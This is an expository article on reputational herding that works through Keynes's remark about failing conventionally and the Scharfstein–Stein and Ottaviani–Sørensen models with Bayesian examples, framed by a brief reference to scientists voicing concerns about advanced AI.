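# Why it is safer for a reputation to be wrong in company: reputational herding and scientists' warnings about advanced AI

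## Keynes's remark and the idea of a reputation for good judgement

Reputational herding means repeating the prevailing view, whatever one's own evidence suggests, because dissent would put one's reputation at risk. It can arise wherever people's careers depend on how others rate their judgement, as with fund managers, stock analysts, forecasters and scientists. A researcher who privately believes that advanced artificial intelligence is dangerous may feel the same pressure when deciding whether to say so publicly. Economists trace the idea to John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that, according to worldly wisdom, "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". *Herd Behavior and Investment*, by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein (1990), presented one of the first formal models. Later work on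 pay and reputation, such as *On the Failures of Bonus Plans* (2015), still cites Keynes's remark as the starting point.

### The long-term investor and his judges

The sentence is on page 158, near the end of an argument about why professional investors do so little to correct the market's mistakes. Keynes thought that nobody knows much about what a railway or a copper mine will earn in ten years' time. Investors therefore follow a convention of assuming that the present state of affairs will last unless they have a specific reason to expect a change. Even the professionals, in his account, are busy guessing what the market will pay in three months or a year.

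He then imagines a reader who objects that a skilled person could ignore this pastime, buy on genuine long-term estimates and grow rich. Keynes grants that such people exist and lists the obstacles they face. The work is harder and riskier, people want quick results, and an investor who means to ignore the market's short-term swings needs large resources and must borrow little. The last obstacle he lists is what other people think. The long-term investor will attract the most criticism "wherever investment funds are managed by committees or boards or banks", because to average opinion his behaviour must look "eccentric, unconventional and rash". If he succeeds, people take it as confirmation that he is rash, and they show him little mercy if he fails in the short run, which Keynes thought very likely.

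In a footnote on page 157, Keynes observed that investment trusts and insurance offices often calculated the current market value of their holdings as well as the income from them. People thought this prudent, but he suspected that it drew too much attention to short-term fluctuations. A board with those figures can judge a ten-year investment after one bad year.

Keynes himself managed money for King's College, Cambridge, with unusual freedom. *Keynes: One Mean Money Manager* reports Chambers and Dimson's view that one of his biggest advantages was the uncontested authority the college's board gave him to invest as he wished. He was the eccentric investor he described, but he didn't have to answer to a committee. His career is only one case and proves little, but it is consistent with the remark.

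### Two claims in one sentence

People use the sentence to support two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that being wrong with others damages a reputation less than being wrong alone. The stronger claim, which is the one Keynes made, is that being wrong with others is better for a reputation than being right alone.

The two claims have different implications for an expert whose evidence goes against the prevailing view. If only the weak claim is true, she has to weigh the damage from being wrong alone against the credit from being right alone, and with good enough evidence she may well speak up. If the strong claim is true, the best result of dissent, being right alone, is worth less to her reputation than the worst result of conforming, being wrong with everybody else. If she cared only about her reputation, she would then conform even if she were certain that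 the crowd was mistaken.

Keynes had come closer to the weak claim five years earlier, in an essay on the banking crisis of 1931. Banks then usually lent only a fraction of an asset's value, and they regarded a margin of 20 to 30 per cent as adequate. But the prices of the main traded commodities fell by about 25 per cent on average in eighteen months, and many fell by 40 to 50 per cent, which wiped out the margins at a great many banks at once. In *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values* (1931), Keynes wrote that a "sound" banker is one who is ruined "in a conventional and orthodox way along with his fellows", so that nobody can really blame him. This is the weak claim, which concerns how much a shared failure damages a reputation. In the same sentence, which he reprinted in *Essays in Persuasion*, Keynes also denies the title of "sound" to the banker who foresees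 the danger and avoids it, which leans towards the strong claim.

The strong claim implies the weak one, so long as being right alone is no worse than being wrong alone. The blog post *Bill Belichick and John Maynard Keynes* (2009) draws this corollary, with an example from American football. Belichick, who coached the New England Patriots, had a six-point lead with just over two minutes left. On fourth down, deep enough in his own half that most coaches would have kicked the ball away, he told his team to try to keep it. The attempt failed, the Patriots lost, and the economist Steve Levitt expected the decision to become one of the most criticised in the history of coaching. The example illustrates the weak claim but does not test it, because it includes no comparison with a coach who kicked in the same position, lost anyway, and drew little criticism.

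Keynes offers no test of his remark and no mechanism to explain it. He does not say why a board that wants good investors should think less of one whom events have just proved right, or why it should forgive an error because other investors made it too. In 1931 he did point out that individual bankers were not responsible for the fall in prices and that very few people foresaw it. That is a reason to excuse them all, but it does not explain why a banker who did foresee the fall should get no credit. Boards may simply be foolish. It would be more troubling if a board that reasoned correctly from everything it could see still treated people this way, because a wiser board would then not solve the problem.

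### Reputation as a probability

Models of reputational herding start with a fact in question, which economists call the state, such as whether an investment is good or a danger is real. Before anyone looks into it, everyone gives the state the same probability, α. Each expert then receives a private signal, which is evidence that others cannot see and that points to one answer but may be wrong. An able expert's signal carries information. In the simplest version of the model, it is correct with some probability *p*, called the accuracy, while an unable expert's signal is a coin toss. Scharfstein and Stein call the two types "smart" and "dumb". In their model, as Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen (2000) set it out in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, the experts do not know which type they are.

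The last piece is an evaluator, who may be an employer, a funder, a colleague or the public, and who can observe neither ability nor private signals. The survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes a common arrangement in which the experts speak, the truth becomes known, and the evaluator compares it with what each expert said and revises an opinion of that expert. This opinion is the expert's reputation, written θ, which is the probability the evaluator gives to the expert's being able.

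Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, fixes the size of the revision. Suppose that experts report their signals honestly, that able experts are right 80% of the time, and that the evaluator starts at θ = 0.5. Picture 200 such experts, 100 of each type. Of the able ones, 80 turn out right and 20 wrong; of the unable ones, 50 turn out right and 50 wrong. That makes 130 experts who were right, 80 of them able, so a correct statement raises a reputation from 50% to 80/130, or about 62%. Among the 70 who were wrong only 20 are able, so an error lowers it to 20/70, or about 29%. In symbols, the reputation after a correct statement is

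θ*p* / (θ*p* + (1 − θ)/2),

and for an error one puts 1 − *p* in place of *p*.

An error here lowers an expert's reputation by about 21 points, while a success raises it by only about 12. This difference is not in itself a reason for timidity, because errors are also rarer, and the average reputation over all 200 experts is still exactly 50%. Experts cannot raise their average reputation with an evaluator who uses Bayes' rule and correctly understands how they behave. An individual expert can still do better or worse depending on what she chooses to say, and reputational herding arises from that choice.

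### Career concerns

Bengt Holmström worked out the general logic in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, which first appeared in 1982 and again in 1999. In his model, a manager's output is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see only the total, which they use to estimate ability and set later pay. The manager therefore has a reason to work hard now, even without a bonus, because employers may attribute part of a good result to ability. Employers know this and subtract the effort they expect, but if the manager worked less than that, they would underestimate the manager's ability. Managers therefore behave differently because they are being watched, even though employers are not deceived. The pressure is greatest early in a career, while ability is still uncertain, and fades as the record grows.

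Economists call this motive career concerns. People act to raise the evaluator's estimate of their ability because their future pay and standing depend on it. Experts in the herding models have only this motive, so they don't care whether the investment makes money. They influence the market's opinion of them through a statement or a decision, whereas Holmström's manager did so through his effort.

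Career concerns need not make anyone dishonest. Take an expert from the example above and suppose the two possible states are initially equally likely (α = 0.5). She does not know whether she is able, so she gives her signal a 65% chance of being right, the average of 80% and 50%. If she reports it, her expected reputation is 0.65 × 0.615 + 0.35 × 0.286, which is 0.50. If she reports the opposite, the two chances are swapped and her expected reputation falls to about 0.40, so concern for her reputation is enough by itself to make her report truthfully.

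In this example, however, the evaluator checks only one statement against one outcome. An error therefore lowers the expert's reputation by 21 points whether or not anyone else made it, and being right is always better than being wrong, so neither claim in Keynes's sentence holds here. Even the weak claim requires that the evaluator can learn something about this expert's ability from what other experts said. Scharfstein and Stein made this possible by assuming that able people tend to make the same mistakes.

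### Other reasons to follow the crowd

People copy one another for reasons that have nothing to do with reputation. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2001), Sushil Bikhchandani and Sunil Sharma name two besides the wish to satisfy an employer. The others may know something that the person copying them doesn't, or the person may like to conform.

When the others know something, following them can lead to an information cascade. Suppose that investors decide one after another, each with her own money and a private signal that is right 80% of the time. Good and bad investments are equally common. The first investor gets a good signal and invests. The second would invest on a good signal and toss a coin on a bad one, and he invests too. The third investor's signal is bad. It cancels the first investor's good signal, but the second investor's choice is still some evidence that the investment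 is good, since he is more likely to have had a good signal than a bad one. She puts the chance of a good investment at 60% and invests against her own signal. A fourth investor learns nothing from her choice, because she would have invested whatever her signal was, so he is in the same position as she was and also invests even if his signal is bad.

The third investor made no mistake, and nobody was judging her, but the result can still be poor. Bikhchandani and Sharma report that when signals are right only 55% of the time, the cascade that eventually forms is wrong with probability 0.434, compared with 0.45 for a person who decides without seeing what others do. Dozens of people may therefore be following a crowd that is barely more likely to be right than any one of them would be alone.

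From outside, this looks much like reputational herding, because private evidence goes unused and everyone does the same thing. One way to tell them apart is to ask the third investor what her own signal was. She has no reason to hide it, and if investors could see one another's signals as well as their actions, later ones would nearly always choose correctly. An expert protecting her reputation has a reason to hide her signal, because a contrary one might make her look incompetent. This difference matters a great deal to a public that wants to know what scientists privately think about a danger.

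*Critical Market Crashes* describes reputational herding as a cascade with an additional layer of mimicking on top. This description is useful but slightly misleading, because it suggests that reputational herding always involves a cascade. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that either can occur without the other, although both produce the same decisions in one special case, where signals are independent and two-valued and payoffs are suitably chosen.

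A taste for conformity is a simpler reason to follow the crowd. A person who dislikes standing out will follow it even if its choices carry no information and no evaluator will ever hear of hers. People can also agree without copying each other, which Bikhchandani and Sharma call "spurious" herding. Investors who read the same news about interest rates may all sell on the same day, and scientists who have read the same papers may all reach the same conclusion.

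All of these can produce the same behaviour, so a record of who did what seldom shows why. Bikhchandani and Sharma doubted that data on holdings and prices could ever separate the motives directly. A more recent study of stock analysts, *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, tries to get around this problem by using the prediction that experts who fear for their reputations should herd more when their private signals are highly correlated. The theory of information cascades does not make this prediction.

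## How a shared mistake protects a reputation: the Scharfstein–Stein model

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein circulated their model in 1988 as a working paper at MIT's Sloan School of Management and published it in 1990. In the model, two managers, A and B, must each decide whether to invest in the same kind of project. A decides first, in public, and B decides after seeing her choice. Later everyone learns whether the project was any good, and the labour market forms an opinion of both managers. B may copy A even though his own evidence points the other way. Scharfstein and Stein conclude that this can be rational for a manager who worries about his reputation, although it is inefficient for society.

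### Two managers and their signals

Investing makes money if the state is high and loses money if it is low. Declining earns nothing. The high state has probability α at the start. Both managers have the same reputation, θ, and neither knows whether he or she is able.

*Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) sets out the order of events. Each manager receives a private signal, good or bad. A then invests or declines. B sees her choice but not her signal, and makes his own. Finally, everyone learns the state, and the evaluator revises both reputations. Bikhchandani and Sharma add that people see the project's return even if nobody invested, so a manager who turned down a good project cannot hide the mistake.

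Because the managers care only about their reputations, investing is just a way for B to tell the market that his signal was good. Economists call such a message cheap talk because sending it has no direct cost. The assumption that managers care only about reputation is extreme, since most real managers have some stake in the returns, and a large enough bonus would presumably change B's behaviour. But it is useful because it means B copies A only out of concern for his reputation or because of what he learns about the project from A's choice.

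An able manager gets a good signal with probability *p* if the state is high and with a lower probability, *q*, if it is low. An unable manager gets a good signal with probability *z* in either state, so his signal carries no information about the project. In the symmetric version, *q* is 1 − *p* and *z* is ½, so an able manager's signal is correct with probability *p* and an unable manager's is correct half the time.

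The crucial assumption is that if A and B are both able, they see the same signal, so their signals are wrong together. If either is unable, their signals are independent once the state is given. As Moreno de Barreda puts it, able managers "observe a piece of the same truth", while the others observe unrelated noise. The justification is that nobody can predict some components of an investment's value. Suppose two competent analysts recommend a copper mine because they find it well run, and then a cheap substitute halves the price of copper. Both analysts were wrong even though their reasoning was sound, while a colleague who tossed a coin might have avoided the mine by luck.

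Agreement is therefore evidence of ability even before anyone knows the outcome. In the symmetric version, two able managers always agree, while any other pair agrees only half the time because at least one manager is guessing at random.

### A condition that keeps managers in the dark about themselves

Scharfstein and Stein also assumed that

*z* = α*p* + (1 − α)*q*.

The right-hand side is an able manager's chance of getting a good signal, averaged over the two states. The condition therefore makes able and unable managers equally likely to get a good signal, so a manager learns nothing about his own ability from his signal alone.

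If able and unable managers were not equally likely to get good signals, a manager could have a reason to hide a bad signal even if there were no other managers. Suppose that good projects are common, with α = 0.8, while *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.2 and *z* = 0.5. Able managers then get good signals 68% of the time and unable ones only 50%. A manager who starts with a 50% chance of being able would have to lower that to 39% after a bad signal, so he would have a reason to hide it. Raising *z* to 0.68 removes this reason because both types then get good signals equally often.

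In the symmetric version, the condition requires α to be exactly ½. Ottaviani and Sørensen object that it can hold for only one value of α once the other numbers are fixed, and they show that without it B may herd even when able managers' errors are independent. Within the model, though, the condition ensures that A can be honest. She has nobody to copy, and following her signal gives her the best expected reputation. She invests on a good signal and declines on a bad one, so B and the market can infer her signal from her choice.

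### What B would face if the market believed him

Take the symmetric version with α = θ = ½ and *p* = 0.8. A has declined, so everyone knows her signal was bad. Suppose for now that the market expects B to follow his own signal too.

Consider a hypothetical set of 3,200 pairs of managers, half facing a good project and half a bad one. In each half, both managers are able in 400 pairs, only A is able in 400, only B in 400 and neither in 400. The table counts the pairs in which A's signal is bad and sorts them by how B's statement turns out.

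| | Right with A | Wrong with A | Right alone | Wrong alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both able | 320 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B able | 160 | 40 | 160 | 40 |
| Only A able | 160 | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| Neither able | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All pairs | 740 | 260 | 300 | 300 |
| Pairs with an able B | 480 | 120 | 160 | 40 |
| B's reputation | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The "right alone" column, for example, covers good projects that A declined and B favoured. Two able managers never disagree, so the first entry is zero. Among the 400 pairs in which only B is able, A's coin toss comes up bad in 200, and B's signal is correct in 160 of those. Among the 400 in which only A is able, A is wrong in 80, and B's coin toss comes up good in 40 of those. The pairs with no able manager add another 100. B is therefore able in 160 of the 300 pairs, or 53%.

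B's reputation started at 0.50. It falls by four points if he shares his error with A and by 37 if he errs alone. This is the sharing-the-blame effect, and it confirms the weaker of the two claims in Keynes's remark, that being wrong in company does less damage than being wrong alone. The difference comes largely from the top row. Of the 260 shared errors, 80 come from pairs of able managers misled by the same evidence, and such a pair cannot produce a lone error.

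Now suppose that B's signal is good, so it conflicts with A's. The last two columns cover every case of conflict and contain 300 good projects and 300 bad ones, so B thinks the project is equally likely to be good or bad. If he declines, his expected reputation is about 0.56, the average of 0.65 (right with A) and 0.46 (wrong with A). If he invests, it is 0.33, the average of 0.53 (right alone) and 0.13 (wrong alone).

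B does better by declining, even though his own signal favors the project. If the market expected him to be honest, he would have a reason to lie, so an honest equilibrium is impossible for B. The project is equally likely to be good or bad. Compared with copying, dissent gains him seven points if it is good and loses him about 52 if it is bad.

If B had also received a bad signal, his evidence and his concern for his reputation would have favored the same choice. Two bad signals make the project 74% likely to be bad, and declining would give him an expected reputation of 0.60, against 0.24 for investing. B has a reason to hide his signal only when it contradicts A's.

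If able managers' errors were independent, B would be judged like an expert on his own. His reputation would be 0.62 if he was right and 0.29 if he was wrong, whatever A had said. If copying and dissenting were equally likely to be right, each would give him an expected reputation of 0.45, so he would lose nothing by being honest. Shared errors make copying the better choice. Scharfstein and Stein concluded, in a passage that Ottaviani and Sørensen quote, that herding requires able managers' errors to be "at least partially correlated".

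### The herding equilibrium

In the pattern that does last, A follows her signal and B copies her regardless of his own. Because the market knows this, it learns nothing about B from his choice, and his reputation stays at 0.50 whether the project turns out good or bad. The figures of 0.65 and 0.46 no longer apply to him, because they assumed the market believed he was following his own signal.

This pattern is stable only if B does not want to break it. Since B never dissents in equilibrium, the market has no experience of dissenters to draw on, but it can reasonably assume that a manager who invested after A declined must have had a good signal. In that case their signals conflict and they cannot both be able. Three possibilities remain: only A is able, only B is, or neither is. With θ = ½ these are equally likely, so the chance that B is able is one in three. For other values of θ, the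 dissenter's expected reputation is

θ(1 − θ) / (1 − θ²) = θ / (1 + θ),

which is always less than θ. Ottaviani and Sørensen give a more general formula, which they credit to Christopher Avery and Judith Chevalier, and it reduces to this one when managers know nothing special about their own ability.

The market marks B down to 0.33 for disagreeing, before it knows who was right. Once the outcome is known, he moves to 0.53 if he was right or 0.13 if he was wrong. Copying would keep him at 0.50 for certain, so he would have to be about 92% sure that the project was good for dissent to be worth the risk, and he is only 50% sure.

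By the same reasoning, B risks more by disagreeing with A when her reputation is better. Suppose the market still gives B a 50% chance of being able but gives A 90%. If B dissents, his expected reputation falls to 0.09, because the market will mostly conclude that he is the unable one. If the market gives A only 10%, his expected reputation falls just slightly, to 0.47. Both figures assume, as before, that two able managers never disagree.

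A compromise in which B sometimes reports a contrary signal and sometimes copies also fails, because he would always prefer to copy. Dissent would still reveal the contrary signal and give him 0.33 on average, while copying would give him between 0.50 and 0.56, depending on how often the market expected him to dissent.

A pattern in which B's choice carries no information is always possible, because investing costs him nothing. Moreno de Barreda points out that B could do the opposite of A every time, and the market would learn equally little about him. The model's important result is therefore that B cannot do anything more informative, not merely that herding can occur.

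The evaluator is never fooled. In the herding equilibrium, she knows that B would have copied A whatever he had seen, so she learns nothing about him from a shared error. A common explanation instead has the evaluator forgive a shared mistake because she puts it down to bad luck. Bikhchandani and Sharma come close to this when they write that an employer will attribute a shared error to an unlucky draw from an informative source, and will therefore think better of the second manager. In the model, the sharing of blame matters only because it makes dissent so unattractive that B never tries it.

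Copying does not raise B's reputation on average. If he had been forced to reveal his signal honestly, it would have agreed with A's 62.5% of the time, giving him an expected reputation of 0.60, and conflicted with hers 37.5% of the time, giving him 0.33. The average is again 0.50. He copies because, once he has a signal that conflicts with A's, revealing it would lower his reputation.

Keynes left open whether boards that punish unconventional investors are foolish. The evaluator in this model applies Bayes' rule correctly and understands B's motives, yet B still keeps his evidence to himself.

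### Whether B's copying protects A

Bikhchandani and Sharma also claim that the second manager's imitation gives the first manager, A, "cover". The idea is appealing because A is also unsure of her own ability and might be glad of company if she turns out to be wrong.

The claim does not hold in the herding equilibrium. B makes the same choice whether or not his signal agrees with A's, so the market learns nothing about her signal from his choice. Ottaviani and Sørensen therefore leave B out when they calculate A's reputation in this case. With the numbers used here, her reputation ends at 0.62 if she was right and 0.29 if she was wrong, the same as if B did not exist.

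If A declined a good project and an honest B agreed with her, her reputation would fall only to 0.46, but if he disagreed, it would fall to 0.13. In the table, A declines a good project 560 times, and an honest B agrees with her in 260 of those cases and disagrees in 300. Her reputation would therefore average 0.29, the same as when B copies her. When he copies her, she avoids the risk of an informed contradiction but loses the benefit of an informed agreement. She might still prefer this if she disliked risk, but managers in the model care only about their expected reputation.

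Bikhchandani and Sharma would be right if employers mistook B's copying for an independent judgement. A would then keep a reputation of 0.46 every time she was wrong. A leader's followers therefore protect her reputation only when the people judging her don't realise that the followers are copying her. When employers do realise it, A's reputation rises or falls with the outcome, while B's stays where it was.

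### When Keynes's stronger claim holds

Keynes's stronger claim, that being wrong with others is better for a reputation than being right alone, is false in the example above, because B's reputation is 0.53 if he is right alone and 0.46 if he is wrong with A. Ottaviani and Sørensen do not examine the claim, but the next table tests it by repeating the arithmetic with other values of *p*. It keeps θ and α at ½ and assumes that the market believes B reports truthfully.

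| Accuracy of able managers (*p*) | Right with A | Wrong with A | Right alone | Wrong alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Keynes's claim holds when *p* is below 0.75. At *p* = 0.6 it holds by a wide margin. Being wrong with A raises B's reputation from 0.50 to 0.57, and being right alone lowers it to 0.40.

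This seemingly perverse result follows from judging B on both agreement with A and the outcome. Agreement with A raises the chance that B is able from 0.50 to 0.60, and disagreement lowers it to 0.33, whatever the value of *p*. The outcome then changes that chance again. If able managers are right 60% of the time and unable ones 50%, a single success or failure is weak evidence of ability, so it cannot undo the effect of agreement or disagreement. If able managers are right 95% of the time, the outcome is strong evidence and easily outweighs that effect.

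For other starting reputations one can set the two formulas equal. B's reputation when he is right alone is

2θ*p* / (1 + θ),

and when he is wrong with A it is

2θ(1 − *p*)(1 + θ) / (4θ(1 − *p*) + (1 − θ)²).

They are equal when *p* = (1 + θ)/2, and Keynes's claim holds at any lower accuracy. The threshold is 0.6 if the market initially gives each manager a 20% chance of being able, and 0.9 if it initially gives each an 80% chance. The claim is therefore most likely to be true in a profession where most members have a good reputation but even the able ones are often wrong.

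The threshold is the same in the herding equilibrium, where being wrong with A leaves B's reputation at θ, and being right alone raises it above θ only if *p* is more than (1 + θ)/2. So the result does not depend on assuming that the market believes B.

Keynes thought long-term returns very hard to predict. That amounts to a low *p*, so his strong claim fits long-term investing better than, say, engineers judging whether a bridge will stand. The claim also depends heavily on the assumption that able people never disagree. If their signals were only partly correlated, disagreement would be weaker evidence against B and the claim would hold in fewer cases, and if their signals were independent, it would never hold.

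Herding does not require the strong claim. The dissenter's expected reputation, θ/(1 + θ), does not depend on *p*, so B copies A at every level of accuracy in the table. The claim matters if B somehow becomes certain that A is wrong. He would then speak up if *p* = 0.8, because being right alone would give him a reputation of 0.53 instead of 0.50, but he would stay silent if *p* = 0.6.

### What the silence costs

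When B ignores a signal that contradicts A's choice, his employer loses the benefit of that information. Suppose that a good project earns 12 million and a bad one loses 10 million, with *p* = 0.8 as before. If A's signal is bad, she is right to decline, because investing would lose 2.3 million on average. If B's signal is then good, the project is equally likely to be good or bad, and investing would earn his employer 1 million on average. But B copies A and declines, so his employer misses that gain. If a good project instead earns 10 million and a bad one loses 12 million, herding does harm when A invests and B's signal is bad, because B follows her into a project that loses 1 million on average. Herding can thus cause too little investment or too much, depending on who went first and what signal she received.

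These losses are small with only two managers, because B's signal can at most cancel A's, but they grow as more managers join. A third manager learns nothing from B's choice, so she is in the same position as B and also copies A. Bikhchandani and Sharma conclude that every later manager does the same, and that the whole group's behaviour depends on one person's signal. In the example, that signal is right 65% of the time, and a hundred managers acting on it are no more likely to be right than A alone.

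Bikhchandani and Sharma are a little too hopeful when they add that the signals these managers keep to themselves would eventually lean towards the truth. All the able managers see the same signal, so in a large group about half the members have it because they are able and another quarter have it by luck. Anyone who could read all the signals would learn what the able managers saw, which is correct 80% of the time. That is well above 65%, but adding more managers would not improve it. If the able managers' signal is misleading, the group would get the wrong answer even if everyone reported their signals honestly.

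The market also loses information about people's ability. If B had been honest, his reputation would have ended somewhere between 0.13 and 0.65, and an employer could have used the difference to decide whom to promote. In the herding equilibrium, his reputation stays at 0.50, so an employer who wants an able person to run the next project learns nothing from B's record.

Scharfstein and Stein apply the model to corporate investment, the stock market and decisions within firms. Suppose, for example, that colleagues in a meeting give their views on a project one after another, and the chair counts six in favour. If the later speakers agreed to protect their reputations, she has learned only the first speaker's opinion. Even if she realises this and gives the other five no weight, she still will not know what they thought.

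The assumption that everyone eventually learns the state is less plausible for corporate investment. If a whole industry declines to build a new kind of factory, nobody may ever find out whether it would have been profitable. Dissenters who wanted to build it could then never be proved right, and managers who wrongly declined would escape the blame they receive in the model.

In the stock market, prices do reveal outcomes. The model gives a reason for Keynes's doubts about professional investors, which Chicago Booth's *Keynes's 'Beauty Contest'* also describes. A fund manager who thinks a share is overpriced may hold it because her rivals do. But the model keeps the price of the investment fixed, which is a serious simplification for the stock market. If fund managers shun a good share, its price should fall until it becomes a bargain. A manager who cares only about her reputation would not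 be tempted, but people investing their own money would be, and their purchases would push the price back up. Bikhchandani and Sharma consider it unclear how much such price movements would reduce the waste.

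## How a strong prevailing belief silences experts without any shared mistake

In the Scharfstein–Stein model, B hides his evidence because able people tend to be wrong together, and Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding depended on this. Ottaviani and Sørensen disputed that claim in a June 2000 comment in the *American Economic Review*. They kept the model but made able managers' errors independent, and found that B still copies A in all but a few special cases. For B to copy A, it is enough that people already lean one way when B's turn comes.

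### Saying what is likely to prove right

An expert who speaks first has nobody to copy. With the same numbers as before (θ = ½ and *p* = 0.8), if the evaluator believes her, her reputation ends at 0.62 if she is right and 0.29 if she is wrong, whichever answer she gave. She therefore does best by giving the answer that is more likely to prove right. That is usually the answer her signal points to, but she also has to take account of what everyone believed beforehand.

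Her signal is correct with probability

p(θ) = θ*p* + (1 − θ)/2,

which is 0.65 here. If it is bad, the chance that the project is good anyway is

α(1 − p(θ)) / [α(1 − p(θ)) + (1 − α)p(θ)].

This is more than one half whenever α is greater than p(θ). The same reasoning applies to a good signal when α is very low, so she is honest only if

1 − p(θ) ≤ α ≤ p(θ).

With these numbers, the range is 0.35 to 0.65. Outside it, the prior belief outweighs her signal, so she gives the expected answer whatever she has seen. The evaluator knows this and so learns nothing from her answer.

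Suppose everyone gives a dam a 10% chance of failing, and an engineer's private signal suggests that it will fail. She now puts the chance at 17%. If the evaluator assumed she was reporting her signal honestly, a warning would give her an expected reputation of 0.34 and a reassurance 0.56, so she says the dam is safe. A 17% chance of failure might well justify draining the reservoir, but her reputation depends only on whether she turns out to be right, not on how much an error harms the people downstream. At a prior of 10%, she would be honest only if her signal were correct at least 90% of the time. Even if able engineers never made mistakes, she would need a reputation of at least 0.8 to meet that standard.

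Some laboratory evidence supports this. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani varied how uncertain the state of the world was and what evaluators believed about the reporters' behaviour. Reporters told the truth more often when the state was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, and when evaluators assumed that reporters always told the truth. The experiment also produced two patterns that standard theory does not predict.

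### Why the original result needed an even chance

Scharfstein and Stein assume that a signal reveals nothing about ability, which in the symmetric version requires α to be exactly ½. If A then invests, B's belief that the project is good rises to 0.65, the edge of his honesty range. A bad signal lowers it back to 0.5, where B is indifferent between copying and dissenting if errors are independent. Correlated errors break this tie in favour of copying, which is why they seemed essential to herding.

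The tie disappears as soon as α moves away from ½. If α is 0.6 and the errors are still independent, A remains inside the honesty range and follows her signal. If her signal is good, she invests, which raises the probability that the project is good from 0.6 to 0.74. If B's signal is then bad, it cancels hers and the probability returns to 0.6. If the market believed that B was following his signal, investing would give him an expected reputation of 0.48 and declining would give him 0.42, so he invests. He would also invest on a good signal, so his choice reveals nothing about which signal he received.

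The condition that Scharfstein and Stein imposed can never hold for B once A has been honest, because A's choice moves the belief away from the only value that satisfies the condition. B then learns something about his ability from his own signal. In the example, a bad signal is mildly surprising after A has invested, and unable managers receive surprising signals more often than able ones. B therefore has to lower his estimate of the chance that he is able from 50% to 42%, and if he reported the signal honestly, the market would on average do the same. Ottaviani and Sørensen saw no clear purpose for the condition.

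B copies A only when she confirms what people already expected. If A's signal is bad and she declines, the belief falls from 0.6 to 0.45, which is inside B's range, so he reports honestly. If B also declines, the belief drops to 0.30 and a third manager will decline whatever she sees. If he invests, the belief returns to 0.6 and the third manager is in A's original position. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that in a long enough line of managers, herding begins with probability one, whatever the prior. In this example it begins at a belief of either 0.74 or 0.30, so a herd that invests is wrong about 26% of the time and a herd that declines about 30%.

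Whether this does harm depends on the stakes. If a good project earns 10 million and a bad one loses 10 million, B's employer would want him to invest when he is 60% sure the project is good, so copying A does no harm. But if a bad project loses 20 million, A is right to invest at 74%, with an expected gain of about 2 million, while B, at 60%, follows her with an expected loss of 2 million.

The tie at α = ½ also depends on A and B having the same reputation. If the market gives A a 90% chance of being able, her decision to invest raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.77, which is above B's limit of 0.65, so he copies her. If the market gives her only a 10% chance, the belief rises to just 0.53 and he can be honest.

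Ottaviani and Sørensen then challenge the claim in the case where it looks safest, when good and bad projects are equally likely at the outset and signals tell managers nothing about their own ability. They add a third, empty kind of signal, which able and unable managers receive equally often. Suppose that 20% of signals are empty, and that A invests on a good signal and tosses a coin on an empty one. If she invests and B then gets a bad signal, he thinks the project is 53% likely to be bad. Suppose the market expects him to decline only on a bad signal. If he declines and is wrong, his reputation falls to 0.29. If he invests and is wrong, it falls only to 0.38, because he may simply have had no evidence. If he is right, his reputation is 0.62 after declining and 0.58 after investing. Overall, his expected reputation is higher if he invests (0.47 against 0.46), so he backs a project that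 he thinks will probably fail, even though the managers' errors are not correlated. With these numbers, no other pattern in which his choice carries information is stable either.

Scharfstein and Stein published a two-page reply to the comment in the same issue.

### What sharing the blame adds

A's choice can affect B in two ways. It changes how likely B thinks the project is to be good, and it may change the reputation B earns from a given result. With independent errors and two signals, A's choice changes only B's view of the project. When errors are correlated, it also changes the reputation B earns. The table shows how much expected reputation B would gain by copying A if A has invested, B's own signal is bad and the market believes B is honest.

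| Prior belief that the project is good (α) | Errors independent | Able managers always see the same signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 points | 22 points |
| 0.60 | 7 points | 28 points |
| 0.65 | 10 points | 31 points |

Sharing the blame therefore has a much stronger effect in this example, although the example assumes that able managers never disagree, the most extreme form of correlation. The prevailing belief is still enough on its own to silence B, because B will stay silent for any gain above zero.

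Ottaviani and Sørensen describe three situations in which herding does require correlated errors. In one, experts know their own ability fairly well, so a confident expert may be willing to contradict A if disagreement alone does not count against him.

Another is where A and B face unrelated questions, such as a mine in Chile and a hotel in Norway. A's decision then tells B nothing about his own project, so he ignores it if their errors are independent. If able people tended to receive the same signal even on unrelated projects, agreeing with A would still make B look able, and he might copy her. But it is hard to see why they would, and Ottaviani and Sørensen themselves don't find the assumption appealing.

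In the last case, managers sometimes find decisive evidence. Suppose able managers find it 30% of the time and unable ones 20%. A has invested on weaker evidence, and B then finds decisive evidence that the project is bad. If errors are independent, B's reputation will be 0.60 if he says so and 0.47 if he agrees with A, so he speaks. Later managers who find such evidence do the same, and the truth eventually comes out.

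If able managers always see the same signal, disagreement itself counts against B. If both managers start with a reputation of 0.5, B would get 0.44 for stating what he knows to be true and 0.51 for endorsing what he knows to be false, so he keeps quiet. This is the purest case of Keynes's stronger claim, because B loses by speaking even though he is certain and the outcome will prove him right. If able managers found decisive evidence 60% of the time, being right would be much better proof of ability, and B would get 0.67 for speaking. Under Ottaviani and Sørensen's general condition, silence is more likely when A has a better reputation and when able and unable managers differ little. B can only announce a conclusion in this model, and a manager who could also show the evidence would have less to fear.

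### Two kinds of silence

When errors are independent and signals take only two values, B's reputation doesn't depend on whether A gave the same answer, so neither claim in Keynes's sentence holds. B still copies A, because her choice and the prior belief together make her answer more likely to be right.

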